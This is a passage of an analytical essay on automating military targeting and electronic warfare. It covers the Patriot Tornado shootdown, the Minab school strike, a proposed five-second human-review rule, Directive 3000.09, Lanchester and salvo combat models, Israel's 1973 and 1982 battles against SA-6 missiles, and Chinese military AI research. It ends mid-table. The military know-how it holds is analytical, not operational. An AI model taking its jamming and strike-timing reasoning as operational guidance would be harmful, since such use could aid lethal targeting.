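A minute should be enough to see a symbol and ask what it means, but the crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and had to speak to headquarters through another unit. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats more than the ones Iraq had, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

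In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot operations in the war. It found that identification equipment had performed poorly, that the system's operation was largely automatic, and that crews had learned to trust its software. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, showing that the first incident was not a freak accident.

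The task force also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose, hypothetically, the software catches every real missile and wrongly flags only one friendly flight in 1,000. For every 4,000 friendly flights and one real missile, it would raise four false alarms and one true one, so 80 per cent of its alarms would be false. A crew that trusts a fairly accurate system can therefore still be wrong most of the times it fires.

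John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, killed about 120 children by most counts. No official finding has established that AI-assisted targeting was at fault, though Klare reports that critics often cite the strike as an example of its failure. An investigating officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor. The available information about the causes comes from leaks, satellite images and officials' remarks.

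Outdated data is the best-supported cause. The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency still had it labelled as part of the base in its data, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that data to produce target coordinates without checking current images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that the military, in its preliminary findings, blamed US forces and old targeting data.

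People had chances to correct the mistake. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that did not connect to the main targeting database. Staff then reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. These details are from press reports cited by 25 senators in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In a separate letter, Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what procedure analysts have for raising such concerns.

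The evidence that haste contributed is weaker but specific. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two anonymous sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

If that is right, commanders had enough time to judge but lacked the patience, since the target was fixed and they had planned for weeks or longer. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Even at two hours per target, 250 people could have finished in one shift. The pressure came from wanting a long list of targets, and no single decision had to be quick.

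Reports conflict on whether AI was to blame. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame over-reliance on it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame the people who built the target list. They said the compound was probably on a list compiled over decades, and that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They also thought reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt it. Cohen's later report of warnings in the database makes this last point harder to accept.

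Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. It is equally plausible that software made it easier to skip the check by quickly turning an old database into strike plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command had declined to say whether AI played a role.

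The military has said little in its own defence. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on "an active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", which made the case "more complex than the average strike", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Hegseth said that US forces never target civilians. An official told Cohen that the investigation needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Missiles elsewhere on the compound could explain why planners wanted to strike the compound, but not why their list included a building with its own fence and public entrances.

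Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in earlier wars often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures could repeat such errors faster. Fewer people may now be in a position to challenge them. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, published by Senator Kelly's office, reports that he told Cooper he understood Central Command's civilian protection team had shrunk from ten people to one.

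### The case for speed

People make fatal mistakes under pressure even when no AI is involved. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A machine that acted on the recorded altitude, or displayed it more clearly, might have saved the aircraft.

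The fair comparison is therefore between a hurried person with software and a hurried person without it. Software does better at some tasks, as it did when the Air Force compared plans in its DASH experiments, but it has done worse at others. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, but the drop in poor conditions shows why a reviewer needs more than an average score to know when to trust the result.

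Faster analysis can also give people more time to judge. Suppose a missile launcher will drive off in 20 minutes. If software writes a plan in one minute instead of the 19 that staff would need, the commander has 19 minutes to consider it instead of one. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven's developers set out to "amplify human judgment" by studying how people decide under pressure.

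Commanders decide whether to use the saved time that way. They could give each target 19 minutes of thought, or handle ten times as many and give each less than two. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to produce as many targets as possible, leaving operators very little time to review them. He didn't say how long reviews take, and Central Command has published no figures. But the reported rush before the first day of the war suggests that commanders are tempted to use the time for more targets.

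Some weapons leave no time for review. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, which shields armoured vehicles, destroy an incoming rocket within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down artillery shells seconds after radar detects them. People can use their judgement only in advance, by deciding where to switch these weapons on, what they may shoot at and when to turn them off. A wrong decision is also less likely to kill anyone when the target is a shell in flight. Talbert, who wants more deliberation in planned strikes, accepts that defence against missiles and swarms may have to run at machine speed.

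### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when operations required. Military services could set longer times, for example where many civilians live.

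The five-second figure comes mainly from driving research. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness, and the gains taper off after about seven, so five is in the middle. Lu, Coster and de Winter's results fit the claim about position reasonably well, but their participants were still getting better at judging speed after 20 seconds. Five seconds is better described as a compromise than as the point at which judgement becomes possible.

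ARI supports its upper limit with research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That finding concerns late data rather than extra time to think. If the display keeps updating while the operator considers the target, a longer pause could improve identification, as the British board believed it would have in the Tornado case.

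Experience also suggests that the proposed minimum of five seconds is very short. Hill and Gerras cite a user of Israel's Lavender system who described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and critics treat even that as approval in name only.

A larger gap in the proposal is that it measures elapsed time rather than attention. Suppose software recommends attacks on 60 drones at once and one operator supervises all the attacks. The 60 five-second periods run together, so the operator has less than a tenth of a second for each drone. If the operator had to give each one five seconds in turn, the last attack would come after five minutes, and the drones would probably have arrived by then. An armed drone that had lost contact with its operator could also wait five seconds and then fire with nobody watching, unless the rule also required a person to review the target.

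The five-second minimum delays an attack only when a person or machine would otherwise act sooner, so it does not affect a commander who already spends a minute on a strike. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers five kilometres in five seconds, so a ship that had to wait before firing at the aircraft about to launch it could lose badly to an enemy with no such rule. ARI concedes that a rival operating at machine speed would gain an advantage, and relies on waivers to deal with it. If commanders waive the rule whenever speed matters, it will cause little delay but will not provide much protection either. It would then mainly affect attacks that are not urgent but that software has made very easy to approve, which are still worth covering.

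A five-second pause would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew already had about a minute. If they had less than ten seconds, as ARI says, the pause would have used up more than half of that time without giving them any new information. The rule also exempts interceptions of incoming missiles, and the software had classified the Tornado as one, so the pause would not have applied. Any exemption that relies on the machine's classification fails when that classification is wrong. ARI acknowledges that the pause might not have prevented the shootdown and says only that it "can make a fix possible".

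The Patriot crew would have had better grounds for refusing to fire with tighter classification criteria, working identification equipment, a link to headquarters and practice with false alarms. In Minab, an hour's pause would have made no difference if reviewers had spent it looking at the same outdated data. A more useful rule would have blocked any target with outdated intelligence until someone had checked a recent image.

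### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, sets no minimum time for human review. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define how much judgment is appropriate or require a person in the loop. When the Pentagon issued the revision, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

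Before fielding a weapon, the services must test it under realistic conditions, train its operators and design controls that people can understand. Senior officials must review most weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding.

| | Five-second proposal | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Five seconds | None |
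| Main safeguard | A pause before each attack | Testing, training and senior review before fielding |
| Defence against incoming missiles | Exempt | Many supervised defensive systems exempt from senior review |
| Who can waive the rule | Operational commanders | Deputy secretary, for the senior review, in urgent need |
| Automatic jamming of enemy equipment | Outside the rule if it isn't lethal | Exempt from senior review |

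The Directive addresses more of what went wrong in the Tornado case than the five-second rule does, because testing and training could have exposed the broad criteria and the crew's habit of trusting the system. But a weapon could pass every review and still give its operator only a second or two to intervene in a busy battle, which the five-second rule tries to prevent.

Neither rule would have made much difference at Minab. The Directive governs weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. An officer who approves a target from Maven and assigns an ordinary missile to it has not used an autonomous weapon, however little thought went into the approval.

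The Directive may soon become weaker. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for operators to exercise judgement.

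Some members of Congress want to put safeguards into law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. A Senate panel has also approved rules on both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

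## When acting faster changes who wins

A military that shortens its kill chain without making more mistakes will gain on its rivals only if completing the chain sooner also wins more engagements. This is the third premise of the case for automation. Writers who hold it usually rely on John Boyd, who flew F-86 fighters in the Korean War and later turned that experience into a general theory of conflict.

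### Boyd's argument about tempo

Boyd wanted to explain why American F-86 pilots did so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He concluded that F-86 pilots had a better view from the cockpit and that their hydraulic controls let them switch between manoeuvres more quickly.

Suppose one pilot changes manoeuvre every four seconds and the other needs six seconds to see a change, understand it and respond. Every response comes too late, because the first pilot has already changed manoeuvre again. If the first pilot changed only every ten seconds, the other's response would fit the situation for four seconds out of each ten. The advantage depends on relative tempo, so changing every four seconds works against an opponent who needs six seconds to respond but would be too slow against one who needs two. Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes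 the aim as giving enemies "dilemmas they could not process in time".

Boyd spent the next two decades broadening the idea (Raska, 2025, *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*). The most important step became orientation, in which people use their training, experience and culture to make sense of what they see. In Raska's reading, Boyd thought the advantage came from disrupting the enemy's orientation and not from speed alone. An enemy who keeps finding that the situation has changed goes from doubt to confusion and eventually to panic.

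This fuller version of the theory supports automation less than the slogan does. Software that writes a strike plan in eight seconds speeds up a decision, but it confuses the enemy only if the enemy can't make sense of how the strikes arrive. An ambush can cause the same confusion after hours of waiting. A jammer that keeps receiving outdated measurements will choose badly, but it won't panic or lose the will to fight, so part of Boyd's effect disappears against a rival that has automated too.

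The evidence from air combat fits Boyd's theory but also simpler explanations. Many American pilots in Korea had already fought in the Second World War. In Vietnam, the Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time, according to Raska, and the US Navy responded in 1969 by founding its Top Gun school, where crews practised realistic air combat. By the usual count, the Navy destroyed fewer than four enemy fighters for each aircraft it lost in air combat before the school opened, and about twelve afterwards. The Air Force's results improved much less during the war, and it did not start its comparable Red Flag exercises until 1975, after American forces had left. Training may well have made Navy crews quicker, but the Navy improved without automating their decisions.

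### Timing, quality and scale

Owen Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that militaries pay too much attention to the loop's speed. A good decision at the right moment can be worth more than a quick one, and a side that runs through its loop too fast may lose touch with what the enemy is doing. This could happen in deceptive jamming. If a jammer creates a false aircraft and moves it somewhere else half a second later, the radar crew may never notice it, let alone fire a missile at it. The false aircraft has to behave plausibly for long enough that the crew believe it is real, so the jammer has to work at the crew's pace.

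Waiting is risky too. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that a headquarters that slows down to stay in step with a changing situation may lose its chance to act. They are writing about the contest to influence what people believe, but a commander watching a missile launcher faces the same trade-off.

Daniels also doubts that Boyd's model works beyond a fight between two pilots. In a campaign, many people go through the loop at different speeds and depend on one another. A pilot who can choose a new target in seconds may still have to wait for a tanker aircraft that planners scheduled the day before.

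Some evidence suggests that tempo matters in campaigns. When German armour broke through at Sedan in May 1940, French headquarters repeatedly issued orders that events had already overtaken, and Boyd used the campaign as one of his main examples. But other German advantages make it hard to isolate the effect of tempo. The Germans had concentrated their best divisions against a weakly held part of the front, while the French had sent much of their mobile reserve towards the Netherlands.

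### Speed against numbers

A simple model of combat makes it possible to say how much speed is worth. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it during the First World War, though an American naval officer, J. V. Chase, had worked out similar mathematics in 1902, according to Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*. Suppose force A has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units an hour, and force B has *B* units, each of which destroys *b*. Force B then loses *aA* units an hour and force A loses *bB*. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

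*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

If *aA*² is larger than *bB*² at the start, force A has units left when force B has none. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

If each unit completes engagements twice as fast, *a* doubles, which offsets an enemy force √2, or about 1.41, times as large. The table shows how a battle to the finish would end for a force of 100 units.

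| Enemy units | Both sides equally fast | The 100 units twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both forces destroyed | The 100 win, with 71 left |
| 120 | Enemy wins, with 66 left | The 100 win, with 53 left |
| 150 | Enemy wins, with 112 left | Enemy wins, with 50 left |

Acting faster changes who wins only when the enemy has between 100 and 141 units. An enemy with 150 units still wins, but with heavier losses.

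By this measure, the time savings in targeting look modest. With a 30-minute flight, cutting strike planning time by 90 per cent made the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. If the number of strikes rose by the same factor, the faster side could match an enemy force 1.22 times as large. The number might not rise that much, since planners can already prepare the next strike while aircraft are flying to the current target.

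Advocates of cheap drones use the same law to argue for fielding large numbers. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND study that applies it to the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War. Under the law, a force three times as numerous would have offset the jet's nine-to-one advantage in lethality. The study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mission command can make a force faster because subordinates don't wait for orders, but the recommendation is not about automating decisions to gain speed.

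The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches targets as soon as it destroys one. If units can't see individual targets and have to fire into an area, a force's strength is closer to its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, rather than by the square of its numbers. Doubling the rate of fire then lets a force match an enemy twice its size. Poor information therefore makes a high rate of fire more valuable relative to numbers, although each shot achieves less.

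### Firing first

Lanchester's model suits guns, which wear the enemy down gradually. One salvo of missiles can destroy a whole fleet, and missiles, unlike shells, are often possible to shoot down. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, built a model for this kind of fighting and published a journal version in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Suppose *A* ships each fire *α* accurate missiles at *B* ships, each defender stops *z* of them, and it takes *x* hits to put one ship out of action. Then:

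ships lost = (*αA* − *zB*) / *x*

The loss can't be less than zero or more than *B*.

In a hypothetical battle, two fleets each have five identical ships. Each ship fires three missiles, can stop two incoming missiles, and is disabled by one hit. If both fleets fire at once, 15 missiles approach each fleet, the defenders stop ten, and the other five disable every ship. If one fleet fires first and its missiles land before the other responds, it disables all five enemy ships and loses none.

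If each ship can stop three missiles instead of two, the defenders stop all 15, and firing first, which had been decisive, gains nothing. Speed therefore matters most when the attack is stronger than the defence.

A larger enemy fleet can also cancel the advantage of firing first. Suppose five ships with the original defences fire first at six. They disable three, and the other three fire back nine missiles. The five ships stop all nine. Against seven ships, the same first salvo disables only one. The remaining six fire back 18 missiles, eight get through, and the five ships are lost.

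*The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) proves that, in its model, firing first is never worse on average than firing at the same time or second. This gives both sides a reason to attack early in a crisis. How much firing first helps depends on the ships. In one example, where each ship fires four missiles, stops two incoming missiles and can survive two hits, a ship that fires first is worth 1.74 ships that fire second.

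Armstrong then applied a version with random variation to the Battle of the Coral Sea, in which American and Japanese carriers struck each other at about the same time on 8 May 1942. The table gives the average number of carriers put out of action. Japan has two carriers throughout.

| American carriers | Order of attack | American losses | Japanese losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simultaneous, as happened | 1.82 | 1.44 |
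| 2 | Americans first | 0.17 | 1.44 |
| 2 | Americans second | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Simultaneous | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| 1 | Americans first | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Attacking first would have helped the Americans more than a third carrier. But a lone carrier would have gained almost nothing from attacking first, because it had too few bombers to stop the Japanese counterattack. In the actual battle, one American carrier sank, another needed major repairs, and one of the two Japanese carriers was crippled. The estimate for this battle is close to that result, but the match is weaker support than it seems because Armstrong took the inputs from historical data about the battle.

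Defences later reduced the value of striking first. Hughes counts 13 of 23 carriers put out of action in the four large carrier battles of 1942, and his model fits those results without a separate term for defence. By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were stopping so many attackers that he had to add that term.

These models are better at explaining a battle than at predicting one. Hughes describes a thesis by Thomas Beall, a naval officer, that tested simple models on 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the results fairly well when Beall entered which ships had fired, for how long and how often they hit. Nobody has that information before a battle, and Hughes argues that adding detail to the models would not help.

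### What a hurried attack costs

Hughes also multiplied the numbers of missiles fired and stopped by factors between zero and one, to account for weaknesses in scouting (finding and tracking the enemy), training and crew readiness. These factors make it possible to compare speed with accuracy.

Suppose the fleet of five ships fires first but, in its hurry, aims a third of its missiles at the wrong place. The enemy's defences can stop ten missiles, so they stop all ten that were aimed accurately. The enemy then replies with 15 accurate missiles and disables all five ships. With these numbers, the slower fleet wins because it aimed properly.

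Speed and accuracy can also reinforce each other. If surprise halves the number of missiles the enemy stops from the first salvo, ten get through instead of five. The attacker needs only five hits, so it could waste some of the ten.

Faster decisions are only one way to fire first, and often not the most important. Armstrong lists others: surprise at Pearl Harbor, better scouting at Midway, a better position in the Philippine Sea, and longer-ranged weapons at Latakia, a 1973 battle between Israeli and Syrian missile boats. Lieutenant Brian Galvin, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1991), also used Midway to argue that a weaker force can win if it finds and attacks the enemy first. Software that spots an enemy ship sooner in satellite images would help a navy do this by improving its sensing, even if a person took as long as before to approve the attack.

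### How large a lead has to be

In the salvo model, a faster decision changes the result only if it changes who fires before being hit. Suppose two fleets detect each other at the same moment, 150 kilometres apart, and their missiles fly at 250 metres a second. One fleet decides to fire in one minute and the other takes eight. The faster fleet's missiles need ten minutes to arrive, so they land at minute 11. The slower fleet has already fired at minute 8, so with the defences in the first example both fleets are destroyed despite the seven-minute lead.

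At 30 kilometres the same missiles arrive after two minutes, and the slower fleet never fires. The same happens at the original distance if the missiles fly at one kilometre a second, because they land at minute three and a half. Deciding faster prevents return fire only if the lead in decision time is longer than the missile's flight, so it helps most at short distances and with fast missiles.

A fleet that finds the enemy half an hour earlier gains much more than the seven minutes in this example. The fleets would also have to be ready to fire. If the slower fleet needed only a minute to decide but 20 minutes to turn its ships and prepare its missiles, little of its delay would come from human judgement.

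Targets that move away create a similar threshold. Suppose mobile launchers stay in one place for between 10 and 60 minutes, with every duration equally likely. A process that takes 49 minutes from detection to strike catches 22 per cent of them. With faster planning and a 30-minute flight, the process takes 31.9 minutes and catches 56 per cent. Making the process about one and a half times as fast therefore catches two and a half times as many launchers.

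If the launchers always leave within 30 minutes, neither process catches any, and if the target is a factory, both hit it. Saving time helps most when the attacker would otherwise be slightly too slow, so the average time per strike is a poor measure of the benefit.

### Running out of ammunition

Faster engagements also use up weapons sooner. In the battle between two forces of 100 units, one of them twice as fast, suppose the faster force needs ten shots to destroy each enemy unit. With 1,000 shots, it destroys the whole enemy force and has 71 units left. With only 500, it runs out after destroying 50 enemy units, and its 79 remaining units face 50 that can still shoot.

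Without the extra speed, the force would still have destroyed 50 enemy units with its 500 shots, but it would have had only 50 of its own left. Speed saved 29 of its units but did not increase enemy losses, because the force had only enough ammunition to destroy 50 units.

Resupply limits longer campaigns in the same way. A force that starts with 1,200 missiles and receives 20 a day can fire 100 a day for 15 days. If software lets it fire 200 a day, the stock lasts less than a week, after which it can fire only the 20 that arrive each day. Either way, it has fired 1,500 missiles by day 15. Firing earlier is valuable if it destroys enemy launchers before they can be used, but less valuable against targets that would still be there a week later.

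Interceptors also run out. In the earlier example of two five-ship fleets, each ship fires three missiles and stops three in every exchange. If every ship carries 12 attack missiles, and one fleet has 12 interceptors per ship while the other has nine, neither loses a ship in the first three exchanges. In the fourth, the fleet with fewer interceptors has none left, and the enemy's 15 missiles disable all five of its ships. Even if it had fired its salvoes twice as quickly, its enemy would have had enough interceptors to stop all four.

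An American Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, which attack missiles and interceptors share, and it normally returns to port to reload them. A navy could save interceptors by using software to identify incoming missiles that will miss, so that the ship doesn't fire at them. This would help even if the decision took no less time.

### Israel against the same missile, twice

Israel fought Soviet-built SA-6 missiles in 1973 and again in 1982, with opposite results. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, the SA-6 was new to the Israelis. Their warning receivers and jammers, designed for older missiles, did little against its guidance signals, and pilots who flew low to avoid it came within range of radar-guided guns. By most counts Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat fleet. About half were lost in the first few days.

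This is good evidence that slow adaptation to an unfamiliar radar can lead to heavy losses. If Israel had devised and loaded a suitable response within a day, it might have saved many aircraft. Losses per mission did fall later in the war, but by then Israel had altered its tactics and received American equipment, and its ground forces had crossed the Suez Canal and destroyed missile batteries there.

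Commanders' quick decisions did not help on the second day. Israeli aircraft had begun a carefully planned attack on Egypt's air defences when commanders diverted them to Syria, whose tanks were breaking through on the Golan Heights. The aircraft attacked the Syrian missiles within hours, using old photographs, but many of the mobile batteries had moved. Israel lost six Phantom fighter-bombers and destroyed only one battery. In Hughes's model, this attack would have a very low scouting factor.

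The emergency was real, and waiting for new photographs would also have done harm on the ground. Faster reconnaissance, or faster analysis of the photographs, might have let commanders attack both quickly and accurately, but approving the attack sooner would not have.

By June 1982 Israel knew the SA-6 well. Syria had kept missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley for more than a year, and Israeli drones had photographed their positions and recorded their signals. On 9 June Israel sent in decoy drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the decoys. Israel then fired missiles that home in on radar transmissions, and its aircraft followed with bombs. By most accounts Israel destroyed 17 of 19 batteries in about two hours without losing an aircraft.

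Israel also jammed the radio links between Syrian fighter pilots and their ground controllers. Over several days it shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and lost almost none of its own in air combat. Boyd's theory fits this part of the battle well, since the Syrian pilots could not work out what was happening. But Israel caused that confusion by cutting off their information, not just by deciding faster.

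Speed did matter within the plan, because Israel had to hit the batteries while their radars were transmitting and before the crews could reload or move. Drones sent back live video to help. An SA-6 battery had four launchers with three missiles each, so a crew that fired two missiles at each target would have emptied every launcher on six decoys. A crew that fired faster would have run out sooner.

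Planners had made most of the important decisions before the first drone took off, so automating decisions on the day would probably have saved Israel little time. The preparation took years. Israel had also acquired better fighters and airborne radar since 1973, and the Syrians left mobile batteries in the same places for long periods. With so many differences between the two battles, nobody can say how much each one contributed to the improvement. The comparison still suggests that learning about a radar before the battle can help far more than making quicker decisions during it.

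### A wargame with robotic vehicles

There are no historical battles in which only one side had fully automated its decisions, so researchers have used games and simulations. The best-known result for ground combat is probably from an Army simulation reported by Breaking Defense (2019). In nearly a dozen simulated battles, a platoon of 40 soldiers with drones and ground robots repeatedly defeated about 120 defenders without losing a soldier. The article put the gain at about tenfold, which is consistent with Lanchester's square law, under which a force needs at least nine times the effectiveness per unit to beat one three times its size.

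However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of speed. The robots were extra vehicles with their own sensors and weapons, and they took risks that soldiers would otherwise have taken, so a platoon with slower robots might also have won.

A RAND experiment came closer to testing what autonomy adds. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame. An American company fought a Russian one in two games set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. In the baseline game, people controlled the American robotic vehicles remotely. In the other, the vehicles could move, find targets and fire without human intervention, and the Americans also had AI tools that gave them better information about the battlefield.

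The remotely controlled vehicles had serious weaknesses. *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021), by Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, who worked on Army robotic vehicles, describes the rules. A crewed control vehicle had to keep its robots in direct line of sight, could operate only two at a time, and lost control if the enemy jammed the link. John Keller (2021), chief editor of the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, notes that the Russian side could also disable the robots by destroying the control vehicles.

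Tarraf and colleagues found that opponents could easily exploit these weaknesses and that the remote vehicles did worse than both crewed and autonomous ones. Players used the robots for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. The Russian force could stay where it was, partly because the Americans had limited means of finding it and hitting it with artillery.

Wallace and Mills call the result "little more than a forgone conclusion". They say the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted", while the remote ones worked under strict limits. Both favour fielding remotely controlled robots soon, so they have a reason to discount the finding, but their criticism is fair. Tarraf and colleagues (2025) confirm in a later version of the study that the Army was not planning vehicles that could engage targets without human intervention.

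Two games are also too few to separate the effect of the technology from chance, and the players had already played the baseline game before the second. Tarraf and colleagues presented the exercise mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out what such vehicles should be able to do, rather than as a way to measure who would win.

The most useful finding for electronic warfare is that an autonomous vehicle able to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link has a large advantage over one that stops, even if both take equally long to choose a target. To measure the value of speed itself, researchers would have to give both sides the same vehicles, sensors and ammunition, and vary only how long each takes to decide.

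## Whether a rival can match or counter the speed

The fourth premise of the case for automation is that a rival cannot match or counter the speed. The side that decided faster won several of the battles modelled above, but only because its enemy stayed slow. If both fleets decide in one minute, neither lands its missiles first.

A rival could copy the technology, for example by buying the same chips and training similar software. It could copy the organisation, meaning the units, training and chains of command that put the technology to use. Or it could counter the fast system by cutting its radio links or feeding it false signals.

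### What China is researching and buying

Older electronic warfare systems may take hours to analyse an unfamiliar radar signal, according to a Chinese military article summarised in English by Chinascope's *People's Daily*. The article presents AI as the remedy, much as American advocates do.

Requests to companies from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) reveal some of its plans. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to find enemy transmissions, identify signals to jam, interfere with satellite links and resist jamming. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 320 kilometres.

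Many of these contracts were small and had to be finished in three to six months, while the Pentagon can take 18 months to buy and approve new software. This suggests that the PLA can try out ideas quickly, though the comparison is unfair to the Pentagon because a Chinese prototype finished in six months may never reach a unit. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to working systems.

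PLA doctrine also aims to slow the enemy down. Under a concept called system destruction warfare, Chinese forces would try to paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes decades of Chinese investment in the country's own command systems and in cyber and electronic attacks on those of other countries. If only relative tempo matters, China gains as much by doubling an American commander's delay as by halving its own commanders' delay.

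Chinese writers are less confident than the doctrine implies. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and found a growing recognition that connecting AI to every part of the kill chain will be difficult and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

In April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai, an engineer at a Chinese defence research institute, reported experiments in which AI-designed signals cut errors under strong jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, according to The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026). If those are errors per bit, a 1,000-bit message without error correction would almost never arrive intact at the old rate and would do so about 90 per cent of the time at the new one. The researchers also described antennas that redirect their beams within microseconds, but the field test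 they cited measured the speed of a 5G phone network. Experts told Desmarais (2026), a Euronews reporter, that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear. Spriet may be right that Chinese decision cycles already run at machine speed, but the public evidence shows a broad effort rather than a fielded capability.

### Placing radars in a quarter of a second

*A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest speed gains in this research. Two of the five researchers work for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company.

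Their software decides where to put four radars so that they can watch an area of 20 by 120 kilometres despite three enemy jammers. For each point on a grid, it calculates the chance that each radar would detect an aircraft there, then combines them:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

A point on the grid counts as covered if the radars' combined chance of detecting a target there is at least 50 per cent. Two radars that each have a 30 per cent chance would cover it together, because their combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. The goal is to cover as much of the grid as possible.

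Older methods try many radar layouts and gradually improve the best ones. The new method uses a neural network, trained beforehand on 200,000 practice problems, to place the radars one at a time without searching. The methods were compared on 500 random arrangements of jammers.

| Method | Average time | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm search | 24.9 minutes | 93.75% |
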